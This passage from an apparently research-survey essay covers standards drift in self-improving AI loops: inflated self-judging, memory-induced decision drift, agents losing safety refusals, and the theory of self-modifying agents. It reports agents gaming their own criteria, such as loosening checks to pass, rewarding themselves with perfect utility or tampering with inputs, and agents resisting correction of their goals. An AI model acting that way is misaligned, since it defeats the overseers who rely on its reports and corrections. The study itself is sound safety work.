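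The sales agent also had uninformative inputs, because every amount was in euros before the Polish shop opened. A checklist that converted all amounts to euros would have passed and failed the same reports as one that added them without converting. An adaptive agent could have switched from one to the other without changing its pass rate, and the difference would have appeared only when a report included an amount in złoty.

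### The X-15 accident

The X-15-3 was the only one of the three X-15 rocket planes with an adaptive flight controller, the MH-96. The controller automatically adjusted the gain, which determines how far the aircraft's control surfaces move for a given input. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), no other aerospace flight accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

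In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to the motor of an onboard experiment, not to the adaptive controller. The motor began to arc a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot had no reliable control during that time. The aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin and came out of it in an upside-down dive.

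Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft began to break up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to be prone to oscillation near maximum gain, and disengaging it when Adams switched to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions first appeared.

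The record therefore supports a large role for the adaptive controller in the final break-up. Its part in the earlier loss of control is less clear, although Barshi and colleagues list as a contributing factor a design that let a controller failure interfere with the pilot's control. Nothing in this sequence shows the slow parameter drift seen in Rohrs's simulations. The MH-96 also changed its gains, not its standard for a good flight, so the accident provides little evidence about changing criteria.

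Engineers continued to develop adaptive control. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) describes how hard lessons about the trade-off between stability and performance led them to adaptive controllers designed for stability. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the agency later used ideas from the X-15's design in an adaptive controller intended for its Space Launch System rocket.

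### Where the comparison breaks down

These controllers usually have a fixed target, which is their biggest difference from an agent that changes its criteria. In model reference adaptive control, for example, the engineer specifies how the aircraft should respond, and the controller adjusts its parameters so that the aircraft responds that way. This is closer to RuHarness, which edits an agent's harness under a fixed acceptance test, than to an agent that rewrites the test. If the test changes too, the error may fall only because the standard has moved toward the output, so proving that the error shrinks would not show that the agent is doing what people want.

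Language models also lack the equations that make the engineering results possible. An engineer can often calculate how much a small change in a controller's numerical parameters will affect the system. The effect of rewording a rubric item can't be calculated this way. It might have no effect, or it might reverse the verdict on half the outputs.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training from human feedback as a control loop, with the model as the system, people's feedback as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. This helps identify what responds to what. But control theory's stability results apply to a language model only if their assumptions hold for it, and researchers usually can't check that.

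In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) examine language models that supervise the controllers of physical systems. They point out that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt, that the settings it chooses come from a discrete set because it writes them as tokens, and that it can be wrong. They treat the effect of wrong outputs as a disturbance. If the system would be stable with ideal settings, and the model's settings usually stay close to them, the system should stay within a range that depends on the size of the model's errors. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

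The template measures each setting's error against the ideal setting at that moment. An agent that edits last week's checklist may not fit this template, because it starts with last week's errors. In the model of summary length, each change to the criterion was small, but the criterion moved hundreds of words from where it started. The template fits better if the agent writes a new checklist each time from a fixed source, or if an anchor limits how far the checklist can move.

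### Two loops, measured step by step

Researchers can measure how a language-model loop behaves even without equations for it. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrite a sentence 50 times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Two loops started from the same sentence, "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations", and differed only in the prompt. In one, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural and fluent while preserving its exact meaning, and in the other, it had to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

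Tacheny converted every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. He adjusted the scores to match human ratings, so that two sentences with a score near 1 mean nearly the same thing.

| Measurement | Rewriting for fluency | Summarising and negating |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
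| Similarity to the original sentence | Settled near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable clusters found | 5, 2 or 1, depending on the setting | None at any setting |

A cluster was a stretch of the loop in which each sentence had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before and stayed within a set distance of the cluster's centre, with up to two violations allowed in a row. The fluency loop passed through five clusters at the strictest distance, two at the middle distance (steps 0 to 18 and 21 to 50), and one at the loosest, which covered the whole run. Tacheny concludes that the fluency loop converged, that the negation loop wandered without settling, and that the prompt determines which happens.

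The sentences themselves complicate both conclusions. The fluency loop stayed on the same topic, but its sentence grew from 11 words to 27. The growth was uneven, with 31 words at step 24 and 18 at step 29, so one run isn't enough to establish a trend. The meaning also shifted, from music connecting people across "generations" in the original sentence to a mention of "time zones" in the last. A loop with fixed instructions can therefore converge by one measure while other properties keep changing.

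The negation loop was also less random than one would expect from the measurements. For much of the run, it alternated between two opposing claims. The claims in the last four sentences are, in turn, that order governs everything, that chaos does, that order does, and that nothing exists outside chaos. Someone who read those sentences could make a good guess about the next one.

Tacheny reports that neither loop settled into a regular cycle, but the cluster test couldn't detect an alternating one because it requires consecutive sentences to be similar. Comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier, as CyberCorrect does with answers, would be a better test for oscillation.

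These loops also had no evaluation step, and neither changed its own prompt. The experiment used one small model and one starting sentence, so it can't show how an adaptive agent would behave over 50 rounds. But the same model stayed near its starting point under one instruction and left it almost immediately under another. An agent that rewrites its own instructions could in principle switch from the first behaviour to the second, and a forecast based on its earlier rounds would then fail. Tacheny suggests building loops that monitor these measurements and adjust their own strategy in response, but did not test one.

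## How bias accumulates over repeated rounds

In the previous section's model of summary length, the bias of 70 words was an assumption. In real loops, researchers have found bias building up in the drafts a model keeps, the verdicts it trains on, the notes it stores and behaviour that no score measures. Only some of their experiments follow a loop over many rounds, while the others measure a single step that could repeat.

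### Keeping the drafts a model likes

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six language models that repeatedly refined their own work, mainly translations into English from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo. In each round, the model listed the errors in its translation and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum score of −25. It then rewrote the translation, and the new version replaced the old one only if the model gave it a higher score.

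Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the average gap between the model's scores and the true ones:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i\big),$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for translation $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its true score. A positive value means that the model is too generous. To check the automatic measurements, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from the start and 50 from the tenth round for each of three models.

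| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. GPT-4 translated one sentence about 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as being about four rats that had developed diabetes. Over two rewrites, GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to 0. The human score was −11 both before and after, because the final translation still mentioned rats.

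Some of this growth would occur even if a model had no preference for its own work. Suppose that every version is equally good and that the model's scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The loop keeps a new version only if it scores higher, so after ten rewrites the score it ends with is the highest of eleven and is, on average, 4.8 points too high. Scoring the final version again would remove this part of the bias, but not the errors that the model repeats whenever it reads the same text.

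When Xu and colleagues generated several translations and kept the one that the model scored highest, LLaMA2-7B's bias grew with the number of candidates, from 8.75 points with one to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32.

Style also contributes to the bias. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations, the paraphrases were generally worse, but the models rated them as improvements. The refinement loops also made text more fluent without making it more accurate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a similar result for literary translation. Across nine models and seven language pairs, refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and moved the text toward what the refining model would have written.

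### Does a model prefer its own work?

Self-preference means that a judge favours its own output over another model's by more than the quality justifies. A model that overrates its own drafts does not necessarily show self-preference, because it may overrate everyone else's too.

Newer tests show that the direction of the bias depends on which model does the judging. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine favoured other models' output, and three were close to neutral. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive scores indicate self-preference, LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 0.307 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229. A loop built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 might therefore discard its own good drafts.

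Better reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the bias. According to *Beyond the Surface* (2025), two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B still gave their own answers higher win rates than the reference judgments did. Instructions may not help much either. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT was still about 84% more likely to favour a candidate aligned with itself after being told to be "neutral and unbiased". That experiment tested choices between candidates, though, not the quality of drafts.

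*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises older work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at recognising their own output also favoured it more. Fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies, so the finding matters more for loops that train the model.

The best evidence against self-preference comes from a task closer to what a correction loop does. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had models write drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a given word. A program found drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix them. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit without seeing that conversation.

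Over 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so the writers were no more protective of their drafts than the other models were. Of the writers' 39 rejections, 38 cited a flaw in the edit. One writer objected that adding a name would break a limerick's rhyme scheme.

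The outside models differed a lot in strictness, so the results for individual families are hard to interpret. Guey and Bougault also used mid-tier models, because stronger ones rarely broke the rules. Still, asking a model about a specific fix may avoid some of the bias that appears when the same model scores a whole draft.

### Training on one's own verdicts

Self-refinement leaves the model's weights unchanged, so bias in a draft doesn't last beyond the task unless something stores it. Training can carry the bias into later rounds by changing the weights. In the 2024 method Self-Rewarding Language Models, a model writes several answers, scores them out of five, and trains to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones. The new model then repeats the process. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that answers get longer with each iteration because the judge favours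 long answers.

Meta-Rewarding tries to improve the judge as well. The same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays three roles. As the actor, it writes seven answers to each prompt. As the judge, it scores each answer eleven times. As the meta-judge, it picks the better of two judgments of an answer whose scores differed. These choices become training data for the judge.

The meta-judge favoured higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it initially picked the higher one 63% of the time, and after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. The judge learned from these choices, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. It also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions required whole numbers.

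The researchers measured this rise on answers that the original model had written, so it came from the judge scoring the same kind of work more leniently, not from better answers.

The actor's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for Self-Rewarding with the same length control. As with DynamicRubric, raising every score equally would not change what training favours, but the ranking becomes unreliable when scores bunch up near the maximum. The judge's agreement with human rankings also rose at first but did not keep rising, which the developers attribute to the meta-judge's growing preference for whichever judgment came first. They trained only the actor in the last two of the four rounds.

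They had more success with length. Their method selects the shortest of the answers with nearly equal top scores as the good example, and the longest of those near the bottom as the bad one. Average length then stayed close to 2,000 characters.

A later paper, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), examines why rewarding a model for agreeing with itself goes wrong on questions with a definite answer. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, and ten attempts give the same wrong answer while four give the right one. A majority vote rewards the ten wrong attempts and none of the right ones. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, so the next vote favors it even more. The method rewards correct attempts only when the majority is right, so it works best on questions the model already gets right most of the time.

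Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with correct rewards and then added different kinds of errors. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from right ones.

Their remedy trains two versions of the model on different questions and rewards answers according to the combined votes of both. When the versions disagree, a wrong answer earns less reward. At the end, the two versions merge into one model. The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and six sets of competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem.

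| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's verdict on its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier method without labels | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two versions combined | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The model lost about half its accuracy after training on its own verdicts. Combining two versions gave most of the benefit of knowing the correct answers, at least on problems where answers are easy to compare.

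The last column shows that every method without labels reduced the chance that at least one attempt would succeed, even where average accuracy rose. The models became more consistent, partly because they stopped finding correct answers that they had previously found some of the time. Two versions also can't correct a mistake that they both make.

### Notes that outlive their context

An agent can carry bias forward without any training if it stores notes and reads them later. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes about a user's private life affect an agent's decisions on unrelated work tasks. In one scenario, the notes mention that the user skims novels, and the agent must choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

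The benchmark has 105 such scenarios in seven professional fields. The agent handled each one with no notes, with neutral notes, and with notes that revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift. A fixed rule then counted the important settings that were worse than the choice made without notes. Across the eight models tested, 5% to 12% of important settings got worse with neutral notes, compared with 38% to 83% with notes about a trait.

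These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some notes also shared words with the settings they affected. When they swapped notes between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4, so shared wording explains some of the drift in Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than half of it in GPT-5.4.

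Notes about a trait shifted Llama-3.3-70B's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to show that trait. The effect persisted with three common memory systems, which often made it worse by dropping the personal context when they stored a note. "Skims novels in the evening" could become "prefers quick checks", and the agent then couldn't tell that the note didn't apply.

Dabas and colleagues measured single decisions, so their results don't show how the effect grows over repeated rounds. But a small share of biased notes was enough to produce almost the full drift, which suggests that the effect may not grow gradually.

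*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a longer simulation, in which a customer service agent ran for 100 rounds and was tested on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that, during the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. Each later refund that earned a good rating would have seemed to confirm it. Ten requests give only a rough measure of safety, but the logs make the cause fairly clear.

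The same researchers also wrote misleading histories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models acted unsafely without these histories, but when given them, leading models chose the action that had earned good ratings before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. Prompting models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

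Repeated rewriting can also erase an agent's notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced the playbook system ACE, describes an agent whose model rewrote all of its notes at every step. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

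The paper's term for this is context collapse, a sudden version of the gradual loss in Chen's experiment with rewritten expert instructions. ACE instead adds and edits separate items, so one bad rewrite can't erase everything, though this may also let a wrong item last longer.

### Safety behaviour that nobody scored

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. Some of their agents improved at ordinary tasks but became less likely to refuse dangerous ones.

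In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. In another, a search procedure called AFlow spent 20 iterations improving the sequence of model calls that an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B used for programming exercises. The researchers then gave both agents requests for harmful code, which had not been used to improve either agent.

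| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals after, with a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Sequence of model calls | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6% in the first experiment and from 54.4% to 83.1% in the second. So in the first experiment, many of the requests that the agent stopped refusing still did not lead to a successful attack.

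The second result arose because AFlow had settled on generating three solutions and combining them, and the combining step tended to favour the most detailed one. Refusals contain little detail. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the agent refused only when all three attempts did, it would refuse $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of requests. The measured figure was 5.6%. Attempts at the same request probably aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking change can remove most refusals without making the model itself less likely to refuse on each attempt.

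The cause is less clear for the stored strategies. The comparison between a prompt with strategies and one without them doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from that of adding any long technical text. Neutral notes, like those Dabas and colleagues used, would help separate these effects.

Changes to the weights took effect more slowly. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on coding tasks that the models set for themselves, and tested their safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell steadily over 200 steps. The researchers also found that safety could decline even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one evolved model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

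Later work has found similar effects, though it did not repeat these experiments exactly. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues in which self-evolving systems lost both capability and safety without anyone attacking them. Shi and colleagues propose human oversight to guard against these losses.

### Which failures a loop can detect

Chen, Wang and Qu sort the failures of self-improving loops into four classes.

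| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming loop | The evaluator shares the model's errors and rewards them | A majority vote rewards a popular wrong answer |
| Collapse | A model trained on its own output loses rare cases and degrades | Repeated training on generated text |
| Diversity collapse | The range of tasks narrows | A model that sets problems for another keeps to the few kinds that earn a reward |
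| Frame lock-in | The loop pursues an objective that is no longer the right one | Records of past failures keep a capable agent from trying a new approach |

Collapse can happen even with an unbiased judge. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs cover some rare case, and the next version trains on 100 of those outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 includes the rare case, which would leave the new model no examples of it to learn from. Later rounds can lose more cases but can't easily recover the missing ones unless somebody adds outside data.

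According to the survey, a loop can detect every class except frame lock-in from quantities it already tracks, such as the variety of its outputs. That seems too optimistic for self-confirming loops. Tan and colleagues needed the correct answers to measure how often the reward was wrong, because 16 identical answers look the same from inside the loop whether they are right or wrong. In the translation experiment, GPT-4 tracked its own score, which went up.

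The loss of refusals doesn't fit any class exactly. Frame lock-in comes closest, because the programming score could be accurate and still leave out something that mattered. But in these experiments the objective had left out refusals from the start, rather than becoming outdated.

### Loops in which bias stayed level or shrank

Bias does not always keep growing. When Xu and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaMA2, bias kept rising in the 7B and 13B models but levelled off after the fifth round in the 70B model. Current models are far more capable, which may help, but the mixed results on self-preference suggest that capability alone doesn't determine whether bias keeps growing.

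A loop can also stop accumulating bias because it has almost stopped changing its output. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a 2025 experiment by DeVilling, *The Mirror Loop*, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round was enough to get the models making changes again.

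Outside feedback had a larger effect on the translations. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's list of errors with one from InstructScore, a separate evaluator with access to a correct translation. The new list gave each error's location, type and severity, but not how to fix it. Bias fell well below its level under self-feedback, and the translations improved. The human score for GPT-4's sentence about diabetic rats rose from −11 to −2 after one rewrite and to −1 after two. GPT-4 could evidently produce a much better translation once it knew where the errors were. In practice, a correct translation is rarely available, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

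Unit tests and other measured results are easier to obtain. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, its development score reached record highs while its results on an external target did not improve. The system detected the gap and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. It could correct this bias in its own criterion only because it had a second, external measurement. The system finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

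Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee stability. Lin (2026), also covered in the survey, trained models on code with a reward from a reliable check. The models' success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero, and standard limits on how far the weights could move did not prevent it. Nobody has yet established how much outside feedback a loop needs.

Feedback also protects against bias only in what it measures. AFlow chose its sequence of model calls using the results of running code, which don't depend on a model's self-assessment. Those results could show that a program failed its tests, but not whether the agent should have written it at all.

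## When a change of standards counts as drift

We can call the sales agent's currency check a correction and its looser word limit a mistake only if we judge these new standards by some other standard.

This is the evaluative lock from the first section, and Koch sees only two ways to justify a change of criterion under it. Either the new criterion satisfies the old one, in which case the old one still governs, or it satisfies some further criterion. In the second case, anyone who defends the change must name the further criterion and explain how it relates to the old one.

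A 250-word summary fails the sales agent's old checklist, so the checklist can't justify an edit that allows summaries of that length. The agent's standing instruction to reduce complaints might justify it, if readers don't mind long summaries. But that makes the instruction the real standard, and the retailer may never have meant it to override the word limit.

Koch describes three ways a criterion can still change. The environment may shift it without any decision. A person may commit to an experience knowing that it will alter their preferences in ways they can't foresee. A system that can copy itself may try a change on the copy and judge the result by its existing criterion. In each case, some existing standard is still in place when the change begins or when someone judges it.

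Under the first section's definition, whether a change is drift depends on how it came about, not on whether the result is good. Summaries that gradually grow to 250 words have drifted even if the retailer likes them. If a manager deliberately sets the limit at 250, the change isn't drift, even if the decision is bad.

### Rewrites that the old standard can prove

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out how a Gödel machine could prove that a rewrite of its own code pays before making it. The machine has a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function $u$. A typical choice for $u$ is the total reward $r$ that the machine expects from the present time $t$ until the end of its life at time $T$:

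$$u=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching}).$$

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber can therefore prove that, if the axioms are consistent, switching is better, as measured by $u$, than waiting for an alternative. The machine's proof must also account for everything the new code will do, including its own later rewrites.

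The same rule applies to the utility function. The machine may replace it only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. A faster way of computing the same score might qualify.

This rule excludes many good changes. Any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time must pass up improvements it can't prove. A machine with limited time also misses those whose proofs take too long to find. A sales agent built this way couldn't adopt the currency check, and would go on adding złoty to euros, unless it had axioms about exchange rates and about what readers want from a total.

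A proof also doesn't show that $u$ was the right function. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. There, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and this counts as an improvement as measured by $u$.

### Which utility function judges the future

If an agent can predict the effects of changing itself but doesn't have to prove anything, its choice depends on which utility function it applies to the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. In its model, every action determines both what the agent does in the world and which utility function or way of acting it will use from the next step on.

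A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. A realistic agent scores the whole future with its present function and predicts how its changed self will behave. If $u_k$ is the utility function at step $k$, $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to then, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, their values at time $t$ are

$$V_{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right],\qquad V_{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right].$$

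An ignorant agent also uses its present function, but it assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, no matter what it changes about itself.

Suppose the sales agent's criterion gives 1 to a report that meets the retailer's standard and 0 to any other, and that 80% of its reports meet the standard. The agent could replace this criterion with one that gives every report 1. It would then have no reason to take care, and only 10% of its reports would meet the old standard. With $\gamma=0.9$, a score of 1 for every future report adds up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Counting only the reports written after the decision, the three agents would see these values:

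| Agent | Keep the criterion | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by adopting a function that rates everything as perfect, and in the worst case it then acts only to survive and keep receiving that score. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal way of acting, every later version chooses actions that are equally good by the original function. The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster.

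Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. That result covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues extend it to every optimal realistic agent, however it chooses between equally good options.

The safety result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must plan optimally and know what each self-modification will do. Its beliefs about the world and its utility functions must not depend on the modifications themselves, and nobody else may change the agent. The result also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its inputs. A realistic chess agent wouldn't redefine winning, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

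Xie and colleagues' attempts to forecast single edits illustrate how far current agents are from meeting these conditions. The comparison still helps identify a common mistake. A loop reasons like the hedonistic agent when it keeps a new rubric because outputs score higher under it. The sales agent did this when it loosened the word limit to reduce failed checks. Scoring the new version's outputs under the old rubric would be closer to realistic reasoning.

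Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that realistic agents have a serious drawback. If the designers got the utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned people's values, the agent will prefer to stop learning. The theorem measures safety by the original function and assumes that this function captures what people want.

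### Staying able to learn

A different test of a self-edit is whether the agent can still learn afterwards. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a "utility-learning tension", in which an edit that raises an agent's present utility can also destroy the conditions that let it learn from a limited number of examples.

Their theorem concerns all the rules an agent could reach through its own edits. It measures their flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can classify in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "pass if the summary has at most $k$ words" have a VC dimension of 1, because some values of $k$ pass a given summary and others fail it, but no value passes the longer of two summaries and fails the shorter. If the agent may also add any number of exceptions for particular lengths,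 it can fit any record of past verdicts on summaries of different lengths, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will judge the next summary correctly.

Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}(u)$ be the set of all rules that the agent can reach while following utility function $u$. Wang and colleagues prove that learning remains possible for every distribution of cases if and only if some finite number $K$ satisfies

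$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}(u))\le K.$$

Here, learning means getting close to the best reachable rule, with high probability, from a number of examples that one can state in advance. The examples must be independent and come from a fixed distribution. The limit has to apply to all reachable rules together, because many simple sets of rules can combine into a very flexible one.

Wang and colleagues show that rational self-edits can cross this boundary. They assume that every edit can add flexibility without fitting the current data any worse, and that the utility function rewards flexibility for its own sake. The agent then accepts such edits forever, and each one raises the VC dimension by at least 1.

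The assumption that an agent is rewarded for flexibility is a strong one, and without that reward the agent may never cross the boundary. The loss of learnability is also a worst-case result, and large neural networks often generalise much better than such bounds suggest. In practice, a checklist has a limited size. If it holds at most 10,000 one-byte characters and a judge always applies the same text in the same way, its VC dimension can't exceed 80,000. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but a few hundred reader complaints would provide almost no guarantee about rules this flexible.

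Wang and colleagues also give a rule, called Two-Gate, that keeps an agent on the safe side. The agent may adopt a new rule only if it belongs to a fixed set with VC dimension at most $K$ and makes clearly fewer errors on separate validation cases:

$$\hat R_V(\text{new})\le \hat R_V(\text{old})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau),\qquad \varepsilon_V\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}}$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is the error rate on the $n_V$ validation cases, $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having, and $\delta_V$ is the accepted chance that the validation results are misleading. The margin includes $\varepsilon_V$ twice because the old rule may look worse than it is while the new one looks better than it is. If $\delta$ is the corresponding chance for the $m$ training cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta_V-\delta$ every accepted edit lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$.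 The final rule's error rate also exceeds that of the best rule in its class by at most about $\sqrt{(K+\ln(1/\delta))/m}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The number of accepted edits is limited too. With a starting error rate of 20%, a best possible rate of 5% and a $\tau$ of one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 15 edits.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Assuming that the unspecified constant in $\varepsilon_V$ is 1, with $K=10$ and $\delta_V=5\%$, the new rule must beat the old one by about 7 points plus $\tau$ on 10,000 validation cases, or about 36 points plus $\tau$ on 400. In return, the agent may reuse the same validation cases for many edits, as long as nobody used them to choose the set of rules or the thresholds.

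One could treat the sales agent's checklist as a forecast of the retailer's verdicts and count each disagreement as an error. The checklist could then change whenever the evidence supported it, with the retailer's verdicts as the further criterion Koch asks for. But the guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside or protecting it with another gate, but they don't claim to have solved the resulting regress. Scrivens (2026) proves a separate limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. Under stated conditions, a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe can't both keep its total risk bounded and allow unlimited beneficial changes.

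### Can people still correct the agent?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the tension to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that an agent must remain teachable as well as behave acceptably today. After any self-edits that its developers permit, corrections from people should still change its behaviour in general, not just in the corrected cases.

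An agent could lose this property without any motive to resist correction. If it learns from both task rewards and human corrections, its edits could gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections. It would keep getting better at its task, but each correction would have less effect. Wang and colleagues propose giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections at intervals and measuring how much it changes. They would reject any edit that reduced this change below a set minimum, even if the edit improved performance.

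Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from a small synthetic experiment. They trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and let another train for longer. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. After both received the same correction, accuracy on related held-out cases rose by 0.50 points in the first and 0.44 points in the second, with reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33 points. The difference between these gains is much smaller than the spreads, and neither classifier modified itself. The study, which Wang and colleagues describe as a toy example, is therefore weak evidence that self-modifying agents lose teachability in practice.

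### The case for revising the standard

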